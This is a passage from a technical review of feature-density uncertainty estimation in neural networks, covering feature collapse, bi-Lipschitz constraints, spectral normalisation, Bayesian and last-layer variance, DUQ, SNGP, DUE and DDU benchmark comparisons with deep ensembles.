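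A network that uses only the first of two coordinates shows the effect. With f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, the feature density is

p_Z(x₁) = ∫ p_X(x₁, x₂) dx₂

and x₂ has dropped out. The table assumes that the two coordinates of the training data are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Input | −log of the input density | Feature density score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 1.96 | 1.04 |
| (3, 0) | 6.34 | 5.42 |
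| (0.5, 100) | 5,001.96 | 1.04 |

The point (0.5, 100) lies 100 standard deviations from the training data but gets the same score as (0.5, 0). Their features are identical, so even a better mixture would give them the same score.

Training gives a network no reason to keep x₂ if the labels depend only on x₁. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, regard some of this loss of information as useful. The density of the inputs doesn't depend on the network, and it includes details that don't matter for the task. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should be high only for unfamiliar inputs on which the network performs worse. If x₂ is irrelevant, the prediction at (0.5, 100) is as good as the one at (0.5, 0), so the equal scores are correct.

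The training data cannot show whether x₂ is irrelevant at 100. Suppose x₂ is the temperature of a machine and the network diagnoses faults. If the temperature hardly varied in the training data, the network can ignore it without making more training errors, even if faults look different in a hot machine. The score would then be low for hot machines, where the diagnosis fails.

### Feature collapse

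Feature collapse happens when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues, who credit the idea to van Amersfoort and colleagues, give it as one reason feature density can fail to capture epistemic uncertainty. In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out that ordinary training does not tie distances between features to distances between inputs, so two inputs that are far apart can have features that are close together.

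Neural collapse is a related effect in which a classifier gives all inputs of one class nearly identical features. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects the two effects and proposes a method that avoids retraining the network. The score suffers when an unfamiliar input falls inside one of the tight class clusters. Tightness alone need not harm the score, because the fitted covariances shrink with the clusters.

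### The two-sided condition

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin et al., 2020) uses a worst-case argument to derive a requirement for good uncertainty estimates. A network should use what it has learned when an input comes from the region that the training data cover. The true labels could be anything outside that region, so the safest prediction there gives every class the same probability. The network therefore has to estimate how likely an input is to come from that region, which requires some measure of distance from the training data.

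Their method, Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. This helps only if distances between features correspond to distances between inputs. Liu and colleagues express that requirement as the bi-Lipschitz condition, which must hold for every pair of inputs x and x′:

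L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖, with 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂

The lower bound rules out feature collapse, because different inputs must have different features. The network that ignores x₂ violates this bound, since it maps two points 100 units apart to the same features. The upper bound prevents a small change to the input, such as slight noise, from moving the features far.

Rejecting a new input as unfamiliar relies on the upper bound, which implies that if the input's features are at least a distance d from those of every training example, the input itself is at least d/L₂ from every training example. The lower bound is needed to accept an input as familiar. It implies that if the input's features are within d of those of some training example, the input is within d/L₁ of that example.

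Even a map that satisfies both bounds can change which of two inputs has the higher density. If f is invertible, with D input dimensions and D features, the volume factor |det J(x)| lies between L₁^D and L₂^D. The score is then certain to rank two inputs correctly only if their log densities differ by more than D log(L₂/L₁). With 3,072 dimensions and distances scaled by between 0.9 and 1.1, that margin is 616, because small distortions in distance multiply across dimensions.

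### Bounds for a residual network

A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch, h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose the branch has Lipschitz constant a, so that ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ a ‖x − x′‖. For two inputs,

h(x) − h(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

The branch adds a vector at most a times as long as x − x′. By the triangle inequality, this can shorten or lengthen x − x′ by at most that amount, so

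(1 − a) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + a) ‖x − x′‖

If a is below 1, the lower factor is positive, so the block cannot map two different inputs to the same output. The factors multiply across successive blocks, so n blocks scale distances by a factor between (1 − a)ⁿ and (1 + a)ⁿ. The table gives these bounds for ten blocks.

| a | Lower factor | Upper factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
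| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 |

With a = 0.9, two inputs 100 units apart could have features only 0.00000001 apart and still satisfy the condition, so the condition gives no practical protection against feature collapse. The bound describes the worst case, which occurs if every branch computes g(x) = −0.9x. Trained networks probably shrink distances much less, but we cannot tell from the theorem how much less.

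A small value of a gives a useful guarantee but limits what the network can learn. Ten blocks with a = 0.1 can multiply the distance between two similar images by at most 2.6, even if the images belong to different classes. As Liu and colleagues note, too tight a limit pushes each block towards copying its input.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, criticise limiting each layer separately because it ignores how layers interact. They fitted the line y = 50x with networks whose overall Lipschitz constant could not exceed a chosen limit. A limit of 50 should be enough, but the network with separately limited layers needed a limit of about 100 to fit the line. Their alternative uses two numbers to set the lower and upper Lipschitz bounds of the whole map directly. It computes the features as the gradient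 of a convex function, which requires solving an optimisation problem for every input.

### Spectral normalisation in practice

Engineers limit a with spectral normalisation. A linear layer with weight matrix W stretches distances by at most W's largest singular value, called its spectral norm. Dividing W by this number limits the layer's Lipschitz constant to 1, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. A ReLU never increases distances, so if a branch is made of linear layers and ReLUs, a is at most the product of the linear layers' spectral norms.

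Liu and colleagues estimate the spectral norm λ of each weight matrix W at every training step by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose. If λ exceeds a chosen coefficient c, they replace W with cW/λ. This limits only how much each layer can stretch distances. The lower factor 1 − a comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, so spectral normalisation provides no lower bound in a network without them.

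The proof requires a to be below 1, but the coefficients usually used for image networks are higher. Liu and colleagues set c = 6 for their Wide ResNet because smaller values reduced its accuracy. They advise searching for the smallest value that keeps the original performance. Mukhoti and colleagues chose c = 3 by cross-validation for a ResNet-18 trained on digits. The theorem therefore covers neither network. At a = 1, a residual branch could compute g(x) = −x, and the block's output, x + g(x), would be zero for every input.

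The upper bound is also of little use at these values. Two layers with c = 6 can stretch distances up to 36-fold, so a residual block containing them can stretch distances up to 37-fold. For the twelve blocks in this Wide ResNet, the upper bound is about 10¹⁹. Batch normalisation, which rescales the features inside each block, can change these numbers.

For the language model BERT, Liu and colleagues used c = 0.95, but only on one dense layer near the output. They did not normalise the main layers because they judged that pre-training had already made them preserve distances. The normalised layer has no residual connection, so the theorem gives it no lower bound even though c is below 1.

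Smith and colleagues found a more basic problem that no choice of coefficient can fix. They proved that a map from n numbers to fewer than n numbers cannot be bi-Lipschitz over the whole input space. At every input, a differentiable network with 3,072 input values and 640 features has at least 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny step leaves the features almost unchanged. Taking many such steps, with a new direction chosen each time, leads to a distant input with nearly the same features. If the steps have length ε and the path has total length C, the features change by only about Cε, which approaches zero as the steps shrink. They used this argument to develop a procedure for finding pairs of images that show feature collapse.

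Liu and colleagues argue that a network can roughly preserve distances even after a large reduction in dimension. This is compatible with the theorem if the inputs lie on a much smaller surface within the space of all possible images, as natural photographs may. But the condition then covers only inputs on that surface, and an unfamiliar input may lie elsewhere.

Spectral normalisation does improve detection in some experiments, so Smith and colleagues looked for another explanation. They treated each downsampling layer as an ordinary layer followed by a step that keeps only every second pixel, which loses fine detail but can keep coarse patterns. They proved that a convolutional residual block with *a* below 1 preserves distances between blurred versions of its inputs if the inputs differ mainly in coarse patterns. A network that halves the resolution twice can keep only patterns whose spatial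 frequency is at most a quarter of the highest in the image. The network should therefore be less likely to lose an unfamiliar shape than an unfamiliar fine texture.

Mukhoti and colleagues cite this analysis to support the view that spectral normalisation leads to the bi-Lipschitz condition, but the proof is narrower. For a whole network, the proof also requires coarse patterns to dominate the difference at every layer before downsampling, and Smith and colleagues do not think anyone can prove that this happens without further assumptions. Their experiments suggest that the broader conclusion still holds when some of the conditions fail, including in the setup of the earlier studies.

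When a standard ResNet halves the resolution, the connection that carries the input past the branch uses only one pixel from each 2 × 2 patch. Mukhoti and colleagues average all four pixels instead. They also replace the ReLU with a version that multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. Both changes let more of the input influence the features, although averaging still replaces four numbers with one.

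The condition also depends on how you measure distance between inputs. Spectral normalisation uses the ordinary distance between pixel values, under which shifting a photograph slightly can count as a large change. Postels, Segu and colleagues warn in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) that such methods can lose useful information or react too strongly to changes, depending on the distance used. They also found only a weak link between the strength of some forms of regularisation and the quality of the resulting score.

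### Keeping information through reconstruction

Another way to prevent feature collapse is to train the network so that its features contain enough information to rebuild the input. In their 2020 experiments, Postels and colleagues attached a decoder, a second network that tries to reproduce the input x from the features. They trained both networks with the loss

L = L_task + λ · MSE(x, x̂)

where x̂ is the reconstruction, MSE is the mean squared error between the pixels, and λ sets the weight of the reconstruction. If the decoder could rebuild two different inputs exactly, those inputs would need different features. This approach does not rely on a distance between inputs to shape the feature space. But the network learns to reconstruct only training inputs, so it may still lose the details that make an unfamiliar input different.

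Postels and colleagues tested the reconstruction loss on two classifiers. One learned handwritten digits and had to detect images of clothing. The other learned house numbers and had to detect photographs of animals and vehicles. Without the loss, the feature density score had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.95 at the layers they used. In both cases, the AUROC rose with the weight of the loss, and small weights were enough to improve it without noticeably reducing accuracy.

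The reconstruction loss also changed the uncertainty score for images close to the training data. Postels and colleagues rotated the digits in steps of 20 degrees and added increasing noise to the house numbers. Accuracy fell in the same way whatever the weight on the loss, but networks trained with higher weights generally separated the altered images from the originals more strongly. Networks that were equally accurate on slightly altered images could therefore give them different uncertainty scores. Postels and colleagues see no clear way to decide which weight is right. Without the reconstruction loss, the score behaved much like MC dropout, and with high weights it was closer to a deep ensemble.

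They conclude that the extra loss is useful if the only aim is to detect OOD inputs. If the uncertainty should also track the network's errors, they consider unregularised features from a deep layer a strong baseline. The experiments used small images and fairly small networks, so the best compromise may differ in other settings.

An invertible network discards no information before its final classification step. The change-of-variables formula applies to it exactly, so it can provide the density of the inputs themselves. Keeping all the information does not help if density is a poor test of novelty, and Postels and colleagues (2022) note that even invertible networks remain vulnerable to OOD inputs.

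### Objections to density as a test of novelty

Deep generative models estimate the density of images directly. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues, among others, in which models trained on CIFAR-10 failed to identify images of house numbers as unfamiliar. Such models can give house numbers higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own test images.

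In high dimensions, this can happen even when the density estimate is perfect. For a Gaussian with 512 dimensions and variance 1 in each, about 95% of samples lie between 21.2 and 24.0 units from the mean. The density at the mean is about 10¹¹¹ times higher than at a typical sample, but samples practically never fall near the mean. If unfamiliar inputs came from a Gaussian with the same mean and half the variance, their negative log density under the training Gaussian would average 128 above its minimum. The training data would average 256 above the minimum, with a standard deviation of 16. Almost every unfamiliar input would therefore look more familiar than the training data, and the AUROC would be close to zero.

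The feature density score uses the same kind of Gaussian, so it has the same weakness in principle. Postels and colleagues observed this in 2020 in the early layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10. When they used the score to detect house numbers, the AUROC was 0.04 at the first layer they examined, 0.03 at layer 9 and 0.09 at layer 19. At layer 34, whose ten outputs correspond to the ten classes, it was 0.74, slightly above the 0.72 of an ensemble of ten networks. When they trained on house numbers and used the score to detect CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC at the first layer was 0.99. One would expect this pattern if the early features of house numbers occupy a small region inside the wider region of CIFAR-10 features.

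Deep features seem to avoid most of this problem, at least for these two datasets, possibly because they form separate clusters for the classes. An input that activates the features only weakly may then fall between the clusters, where the density is low, instead of at the centre of one broad cloud. Kamoi and Kobayashi's AUROC of 0.94 for the same task supports the view that deep features mostly avoid the problem.

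Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a typicality test, which flags an input if its log density is far above or below the average. Applied to features, the test would also flag vectors unusually close to a cluster's centre. This could help in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network, where house numbers nearly always scored lower than familiar images. But it could also wrongly flag especially clear examples of a class, if their features lie close to the class mean.

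Le Lan and Dinh's own objection applies to both tests. They start from the principle that an invertible change of coordinates should not affect whether something is an anomaly, because it preserves information. Density violates this principle, as the example with x² showed. They proved that for almost any ranking of the inputs, some continuous invertible map produces densities with that ranking. Another map makes the density uniform, so neither test can identify outliers. Requiring the features to follow a fixed distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, doesn't solve the problem, because a map can leave that distribution unchanged while swapping the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one.

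The objection extends to learned features, including those that contain only information relevant to the task. A ten-class softmax depends on at most nine directions in feature space. In a network with 512 features, a nonlinear change of coordinates in the other 503 directions could reorder the density scores without changing any prediction or the training loss. This matters because, as Kamoi and Kobayashi found, directions that the classifier hardly uses carry much of the signal.

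The proof shows that density cannot guarantee anomaly detection in every coordinate system, but density may still work in the coordinates that a particular network has learned. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose coordinates to defeat a detector, although camera settings and image processing also change coordinates. Linear changes of coordinates do not affect how points rank by density. One therefore has to test a given network to learn whether its features suit the score.

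Le Lan and Dinh recommend making the assumptions explicit, for example by comparing the density p with a background density q that describes where anomalies come from. An invertible map divides both densities by the same volume factor, which cancels in the ratio:

p_Z(f(x)) / q_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / q_X(x)

The density ratio does not depend on the coordinates, but it requires choosing q. Using density alone is equivalent to choosing a uniform q in the network's feature coordinates. The relative Mahalanobis score resembles a density ratio, with a single Gaussian fitted to all the data as the background. Its ranking can still change under a nonlinear map, because the change-of-variables factor cancels for the true densities but not for Gaussians refitted in the new coordinates.

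## How feature density relates to Bayesian uncertainty

Bayesian networks and ensembles measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the prediction changes across plausible settings of the weights. The feature density method does not vary the weights, so it needs a separate argument that it measures epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues start from a working definition in which epistemic uncertainty at an input falls once the network has trained on it. They argue that feature density fits this definition because adding an unfamiliar input to the training set and refitting the mixture raises the density at that input's features, which lowers the estimated uncertainty.

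If the features stay fixed, this step can be proved for a mixture fitted by maximum likelihood. The old mixture maximises the likelihood of the old training features, and the new one maximises the likelihood of those features and the added point together. The new mixture cannot give the old features a higher likelihood than the old mixture did, so it must give the added point a likelihood at least as high as before. The proof assumes that the fit finds the best mixture, which EM does not guarantee. It also does not cover retraining, which moves the features, although Mukhoti and colleagues found that density rose as they trained on larger sets of ambiguous digits.

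The definition is only a minimum requirement. A count of similar training examples would also satisfy it without using anything about the prediction.

### What density leaves out

Feature density does not measure how hard the function is to learn. Suppose the training features are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the target is constant up to 1 but oscillates rapidly after that. The density is the same at 0.5 and 1.5, yet a network trained on few examples will predict well at 0.5 and may be far off at 1.5. An ensemble could detect the difference because its members may make different predictions at 1.5. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) cites extensive experiments in which feature density alone did not indicate whether a prediction was correct.

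Both approaches can miss errors that every model of the same form makes. For example, the least-squares line fitted to y = x² at x = 1, 2 and 3 is y = 4x − 3.33, which gives 20.67 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. Least squares has only one solution in this case, so an ensemble of lines trained from different starting weights would all give the same wrong answer. A Gaussian fitted to the three inputs would flag x = 6, which is 4.9 standard deviations from the mean. But density does not help with errors inside the range of the training data. Even with unlimited examples spread evenly between 1 and 3, the best line is still wrong by 0.33 at x = 2, in the middle of that range.

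Neural networks are more flexible than lines, but they can still make the same errors. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, warn that networks trained on the same atomic data can make similar errors on arrangements of atoms they have not seen, so their agreement does not show that an arrangement resembles the training data. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, found the same problem in a two-dimensional example with two crescent-shaped classes. Their ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes and stayed confident far from all the data.

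Some researchers interpret the distance as aleatoric uncertainty instead. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) fits one Gaussian to the features of a fixed network and uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure blur, occlusion and other damage to the input. A blurred photograph can be far from the training features both because blurred photographs were rare in training and because blur removes information. Adding many blurred photographs to the training set would reduce the distance without restoring the lost information. The distance is therefore closer to epistemic uncertainty under the working definition, even when aleatoric damage is the reason the input is far from the training features.

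### An exact match in linear regression

In one case, the link between distance and Bayesian uncertainty is exact. Take n training examples with fixed feature vectors zᵢ and mean μ, and model the target as

y = a + bᵀ(z − μ) + noise

where the noise has variance s². A flat prior treats all values of the intercept a and the slopes b as equally plausible beforehand. The posterior is then a Gaussian centred on the least-squares solution. Because the centred features sum to zero, a and b are uncorrelated, with

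Var(a) = s² / n

Cov(b) = s² C⁻¹ / n, where C = (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The variance of the fitted value at a new feature vector z is the sum of the two contributions:

Var(a + bᵀ(z − μ)) = s²/n + s² (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) / n = s² (1 + d²) / n

Here d is the Mahalanobis distance from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, with its covariance computed by dividing by n instead of n − 1. The score for that Gaussian is a constant plus d²/2, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the Bayesian variance. A new measurement has an additional variance of s², which is aleatoric and does not shrink with more data.

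For training features 1, 2 and 3, the mean is 2 and C is 2/3.

| Feature value | d² | Variance of fitted value, divided by s² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 6 | 2.33 |
| 6 | 24 | 8.33 |

The labels do not appear in the calculation, so labels of 1, 2 and 3 give the same factors as labels of 5, −4 and 9. The labels matter only if s² has to be estimated from the residuals, and then they multiply every variance by the same amount. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* that many Bayesian variance formulas are squared Mahalanobis distances that are largely independent of the target values. Density therefore shares the weakness of ignoring the labels with a standard Bayesian calculation.

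The two quantities respond differently to new data. The next table shows what happens when a fourth example is added at 6.

| Feature value | Variance factor before | Variance factor after | Density before | Density after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 8.33 | 0.89 | 0.000003 | 0.059 |

At 6, both measures show less uncertainty after the addition. At 2, the Bayesian variance falls slightly, but the density falls by more than half, so the uncertainty score there rises. Because a density must integrate to one, raising it in one place lowers it elsewhere, even though the new example has removed no information about the old ones. The two measures also respond differently to dataset size. A hundred times as many independent examples with the same mean and spread would divide the Bayesian variance by 100 but leave the density unchanged. The exact match therefore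 holds only for ranking inputs under a single training set.

### Clusters, priors and learned features

With several clusters, feature density and regression variance can rank inputs by uncertainty in opposite orders. Suppose the training features are −6, −5, −4, 4, 5 and 6. Linear regression has its lowest variance at 0, the overall mean, with a factor of 0.17, compared with 0.33 at 5. But a mixture with one Gaussian for each group gives a density about 70 million times lower at 0 than at 5. The regression is right if the target is linear in the feature, because the two groups then determine the height of the line between them, but it is overconfident if the function can bend in the gap. Lysogorskiy and colleagues object to using a single cluster because inputs that appear familiar under it may lie in gaps with no data.

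A Bayesian model can be made to behave more like the mixture by fitting a separate regression to each cluster. Grasselli and colleagues give the variance when independent models are combined with weights πₖ that depend on the input:

σ² = Σₖ πₖ² σₖ²

At 0, each regression has a weight of 0.5 and a variance factor of 12.83, so the combined factor is 6.42, compared with 0.33 at 5. The gap now has high uncertainty, but only because the model assumes that each group follows its own line.

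A Gaussian prior on the slopes acts much like shrinkage. It replaces nC with nC + ς²I, where ς² sets the strength of the prior. A direction with no variation in the training data then has a large but finite variance. With 1,000 examples and ς² = 10, the prior adds the equivalent of 0.01 to the feature variance in every direction. This amount decreases as the dataset grows, unlike shrinkage with a fixed ρ.

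The exact match does not hold for classification, even with one cluster. In a two-class model, each training example contributes to the posterior in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability. An example predicted at 0.5 therefore counts about 25 times as much as one predicted at 0.99, whereas a density fitted to the same features weights them equally.

The regression formula also treats the features as known, even though the neural network learned them from the same data and labels. If two different inputs have the same features, they get the same variance, so feature collapse affects the Bayesian calculation as much as the density score.

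### Last-layer methods and prediction rigidity

Last-layer methods apply the regression formula to a trained network by keeping its features fixed and placing a distribution only on the final weights. Bigi, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks*, derive the formula differently, by asking how much worse the model would fit its training data if its prediction at a new input had to change.

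They force the prediction to take a value ε, adjust the weights to minimise the training loss under that constraint, and measure how sharply the loss rises as ε moves away from the original prediction. The curvature of this rise is the prediction rigidity, R. If g is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, then

1/R = gᵀ H⁻¹ g

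A prediction is flexible, and so has low rigidity and high uncertainty, when changing it raises the training loss only a little. Suppose the training features are 1, 2 and 3, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. Moving the fitted line by one unit at 2 raises the loss by 1.5, because the whole line has to shift. Moving it by one unit at 6 raises the loss by only 0.06, because the line can tilt instead. The first increase is 25 times the second, which matches the ratio of the Bayesian variance at 6 to that at 2.

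Bigi and colleagues show that the calculation is equivalent to a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior by a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. A full network has too many weights for H to fit in memory, so they use only the final layer:

σ² = α² fᵀ (FᵀF + ς²I)⁻¹ f

Here f is the new input's feature vector, and the rows of F are the training feature vectors. The constant α² has to be calibrated on validation data. Calibration converts the result into an expected error in the target's units, which a density score alone does not provide.

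The formula contains no mean, so without an intercept it measures distance from the origin. For the training features 1, 2 and 3, the factor is then x²/14, which is zero at x = 0 because every line through the origin gives the same prediction there. Adding a constant feature, which acts as the intercept, makes the factor depend on distance from the mean instead. Bigi and colleagues account for the intercept this way, but found that omitting it hardly changed their results.

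Bigi and colleagues compared the method with deep ensembles on nine regression datasets, using the negative log-likelihood, which penalises inaccurate predictions and variances that are too large or too small. The ensembles did better on seven, even though their predictions were usually less accurate. One likely reason is that each ensemble member also learns how the noise varies between inputs. In another test, they trained and calibrated a model on Californian houses far from the ocean, then applied it to houses near the ocean. The estimated errors rose and remained accurate.

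*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) learns the distribution of the final-layer weights during training. It still computes the variance in one pass, as fᵀSf, where f is the feature vector and S is the learned covariance of the weights. *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (2025) replaces the feature vector with the gradient with respect to the network's weights. With a suitable choice of covariance, this gives a Mahalanobis distance between gradients.

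*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the earlier layers matter. It compares a last-layer model with a larger one that lets all the weights vary but treats the network's output as linear in them. For randomly initialised networks, the paper's theory gives the larger model an advantage only when training examples greatly outnumber the units in a layer. That situation is common, but in the experiments the advantage disappeared once the networks had been trained. When the language model GPT-2 classified film reviews, the two models detected errors about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.82 for the last-layer model and 0.84 for the larger one. The last-layer model took 0.26 hours and the larger one took 2.55.

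Wilson and colleagues infer that epistemic uncertainty comes more from how a network uses its features than from the features themselves. The comparison supports this only for models close to one trained network, because both models start from the same weights. Deep ensembles, whose members learn different features, performed best in the image experiments where it was feasible to use them.

### DUQ, SNGP and DUE

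Three single-pass methods combine distance in feature space with a specially trained output layer.

**Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ)**, introduced by van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax with a learned centre, or centroid, for each class. For a feature vector f, the similarity to class c is

K_c = exp( −‖W_c f − e_c‖² / (2mσ²) )

where e_c is the centroid, W_c is a learned matrix, m is the number of entries in the centroid and σ sets the length scale. The network predicts the class with the highest similarity, and a low highest similarity means high uncertainty. W_c does a job like whitening in the Mahalanobis distance, but training chooses it to separate the classes instead of computing it from their covariance. The centroids follow a moving average of the transformed features of their classes.

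To prevent feature collapse, DUQ penalises the network when the gradient of the summed similarities with respect to the input is much longer or shorter than 1. Penalising only long gradients did not work well on the two-crescent example. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of this result speculative, because the penalty controls sensitivity in only one direction at each input. DUQ can also be difficult to train. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), it failed to reach reasonable accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until the researchers replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation and chose the other settings carefully.

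In **SNGP**, the method of Liu and colleagues, the output layer is a Gaussian process. An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on distance from the boundaries between classes, as *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains, and not on distance from the training features. The Gaussian process measures the similarity of two feature vectors by

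k(z, z′) = exp( −‖z − z′‖² / 2 )

Each training example reduces the variance only in its neighbourhood. In the earlier example with groups around −5 and 5, the variance at 0 would be almost as high as before training, because the nearest examples are 4 units away and have a similarity of only 0.0003. The Gaussian process therefore has high variance in the gap without anyone choosing a number of clusters. Far from all the data, its variance levels off, while the variance in linear regression grows without limit.

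An exact Gaussian process requires inverting a matrix with one row per training example. SNGP avoids this by passing the features through a fixed set of random cosine functions, φ(z) = cos(Wz + b), and fitting a Bayesian linear model to the results. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) writes the resulting variance as

φ(z)ᵀ (ΨᵀΨ + I)⁻¹ φ(z)

where the rows of Ψ describe the training examples. This is the last-layer formula with a prior, applied to cosine features. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) points out what it omits: the layer expresses uncertainty over the features it receives but not over the network's parameters, as an ensemble would.

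**Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE)**, described in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), approximates the Gaussian process with inducing points instead of random cosine functions. Inducing points are a limited set of learned locations that summarise the training data. Earlier methods of this kind suffered from feature collapse, so DUE also constrains how far the network can shrink or stretch distances.

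| Method | Summary of the training data | When it is learned |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | Cluster means and covariances | After training |
| Prediction rigidity | One matrix of feature products | After training |
| DUQ | One centroid and matrix per class | During training |
| SNGP | Bayesian linear model on cosine features | During training |
| DUE | Gaussian process with inducing points | During training |

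DUQ and SNGP do not cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose two DUQ centroids are 4 units apart, and an input at distance d from a centroid has similarity exp(−d²/2) to it. An ambiguous input halfway between the centroids has a similarity of 0.14 to each. An unfamiliar input 2 units beyond one centroid has a similarity of 0.14 to the closest centroid, so DUQ gives both inputs the same uncertainty. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty estimation, accordingly treats DUQ's distance as total uncertainty. SNGP's variance could in theory be used to separate the two kinds, but Mukhoti and colleagues note that this would require the covariance between classes, which SNGP does not model.

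### Why DDU uses density and softmax entropy separately

Mukhoti and colleagues justify DDU's separate use of density and softmax entropy with two propositions.

An input on which an ensemble disagrees more can still get a lower softmax entropy from one of its members. Suppose an ambiguous familiar input has a predictive entropy of 1.00 bits, of which 0.10 comes from disagreement, and an unfamiliar input has a predictive entropy of 0.95 bits, of which 0.50 comes from disagreement. Subtracting the disagreement gives the members' average entropy, which is 0.90 bits on the familiar input and 0.45 on the unfamiliar one. At least one member's entropy must therefore be at least 0.45 bits lower on the unfamiliar input. An engineer who had trained only that network would conclude from its softmax entropy that the unfamiliar input was the safer of the two.

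The result shows that an ensemble's disagreement performing well is no reason to trust the entropy of a single member. It requires the two predictive entropies to be similar, and it does not identify which network will fail. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained 30 networks on CIFAR-10, the distribution of softmax entropy on house numbers varied considerably between networks.

The second proposition is that one class-wise mixture generally cannot be the best at both estimating density and predicting classes. The average loss on features and labels together splits into two parts:

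loss(features and labels) = loss(labels given features) + loss(features)

At the best joint fit, any small change that improves one part worsens the other, unless both are already at their best. Both can be at their best when the classes are perfectly separated in feature space, but ambiguous data rule that out. The losses on the synthetic example with 4% wrong labels were as follows (lower is better).

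| Mixture optimised for | Loss on labels given features | Loss on features |
|---|---|---|
| Labels given features | 0.179 | 5.30 |
| Features and labels together | 0.217 | 4.76 |
| Features alone | not applicable | 4.71 |

The Gaussians of different classes have to overlap widely to represent ambiguity, which makes the density too spread out. Fitting them tightly improves the density but makes the class probabilities too confident. The joint fit, which DDU uses, comes close to the best density in this example, but its loss on the labels is about 21% higher than the minimum. A separately trained softmax avoids this extra loss.

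DDU therefore checks the density before using the entropy:

| Feature density | Softmax entropy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Familiar and clear, so use the prediction |
| High | High | Familiar but ambiguous, so expect the label to vary |
| Low | Low or high | Unfamiliar, so trust neither the prediction nor the entropy |

The order matters because softmax entropy can be interpreted reliably only where the network has seen similar data. Density cannot replace entropy there, since clear and ambiguous familiar inputs can have similar densities. DDU can also fail without warning in the case described by the first row. If the function is hard to learn in a dense region, a confident mistake has high density and low entropy, and only a measure that compares different models might detect it.

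## Detecting unfamiliar images: comparisons with ensembles and other methods

The main image experiments comparing feature density with deep ensembles tested DDU, which Mukhoti and colleagues released in 2021 and published in revised form in 2023. They trained Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10, mixed its test images with images from another set, and checked whether the other images received higher uncertainty. The other sets included SVHN, whose house numbers look quite unlike CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (shrunken ImageNet photographs), which are harder to tell apart from CIFAR-10 because they also show animals, vehicles and everyday objects. The figures are AUROCs averaged over 25 runs.

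| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 95.98% |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 94.60% |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 96.04% |
| DDU feature density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 95.97% |
| Five-network ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 96.59% |
| Five-network ensemble, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 | 96.59% |

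Feature density detects unfamiliar images clearly better than softmax entropy and about as well as the ensemble. Its lead over the ensemble on SVHN is smaller than the spread between runs. The ensemble's lead on CIFAR-100 is larger than the spread, but given pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the ensemble correctly orders only about 8 more pairs per 1,000. With three other network designs trained on CIFAR-10, DDU and the better of the ensemble's two scores never differed by more than 0.005.

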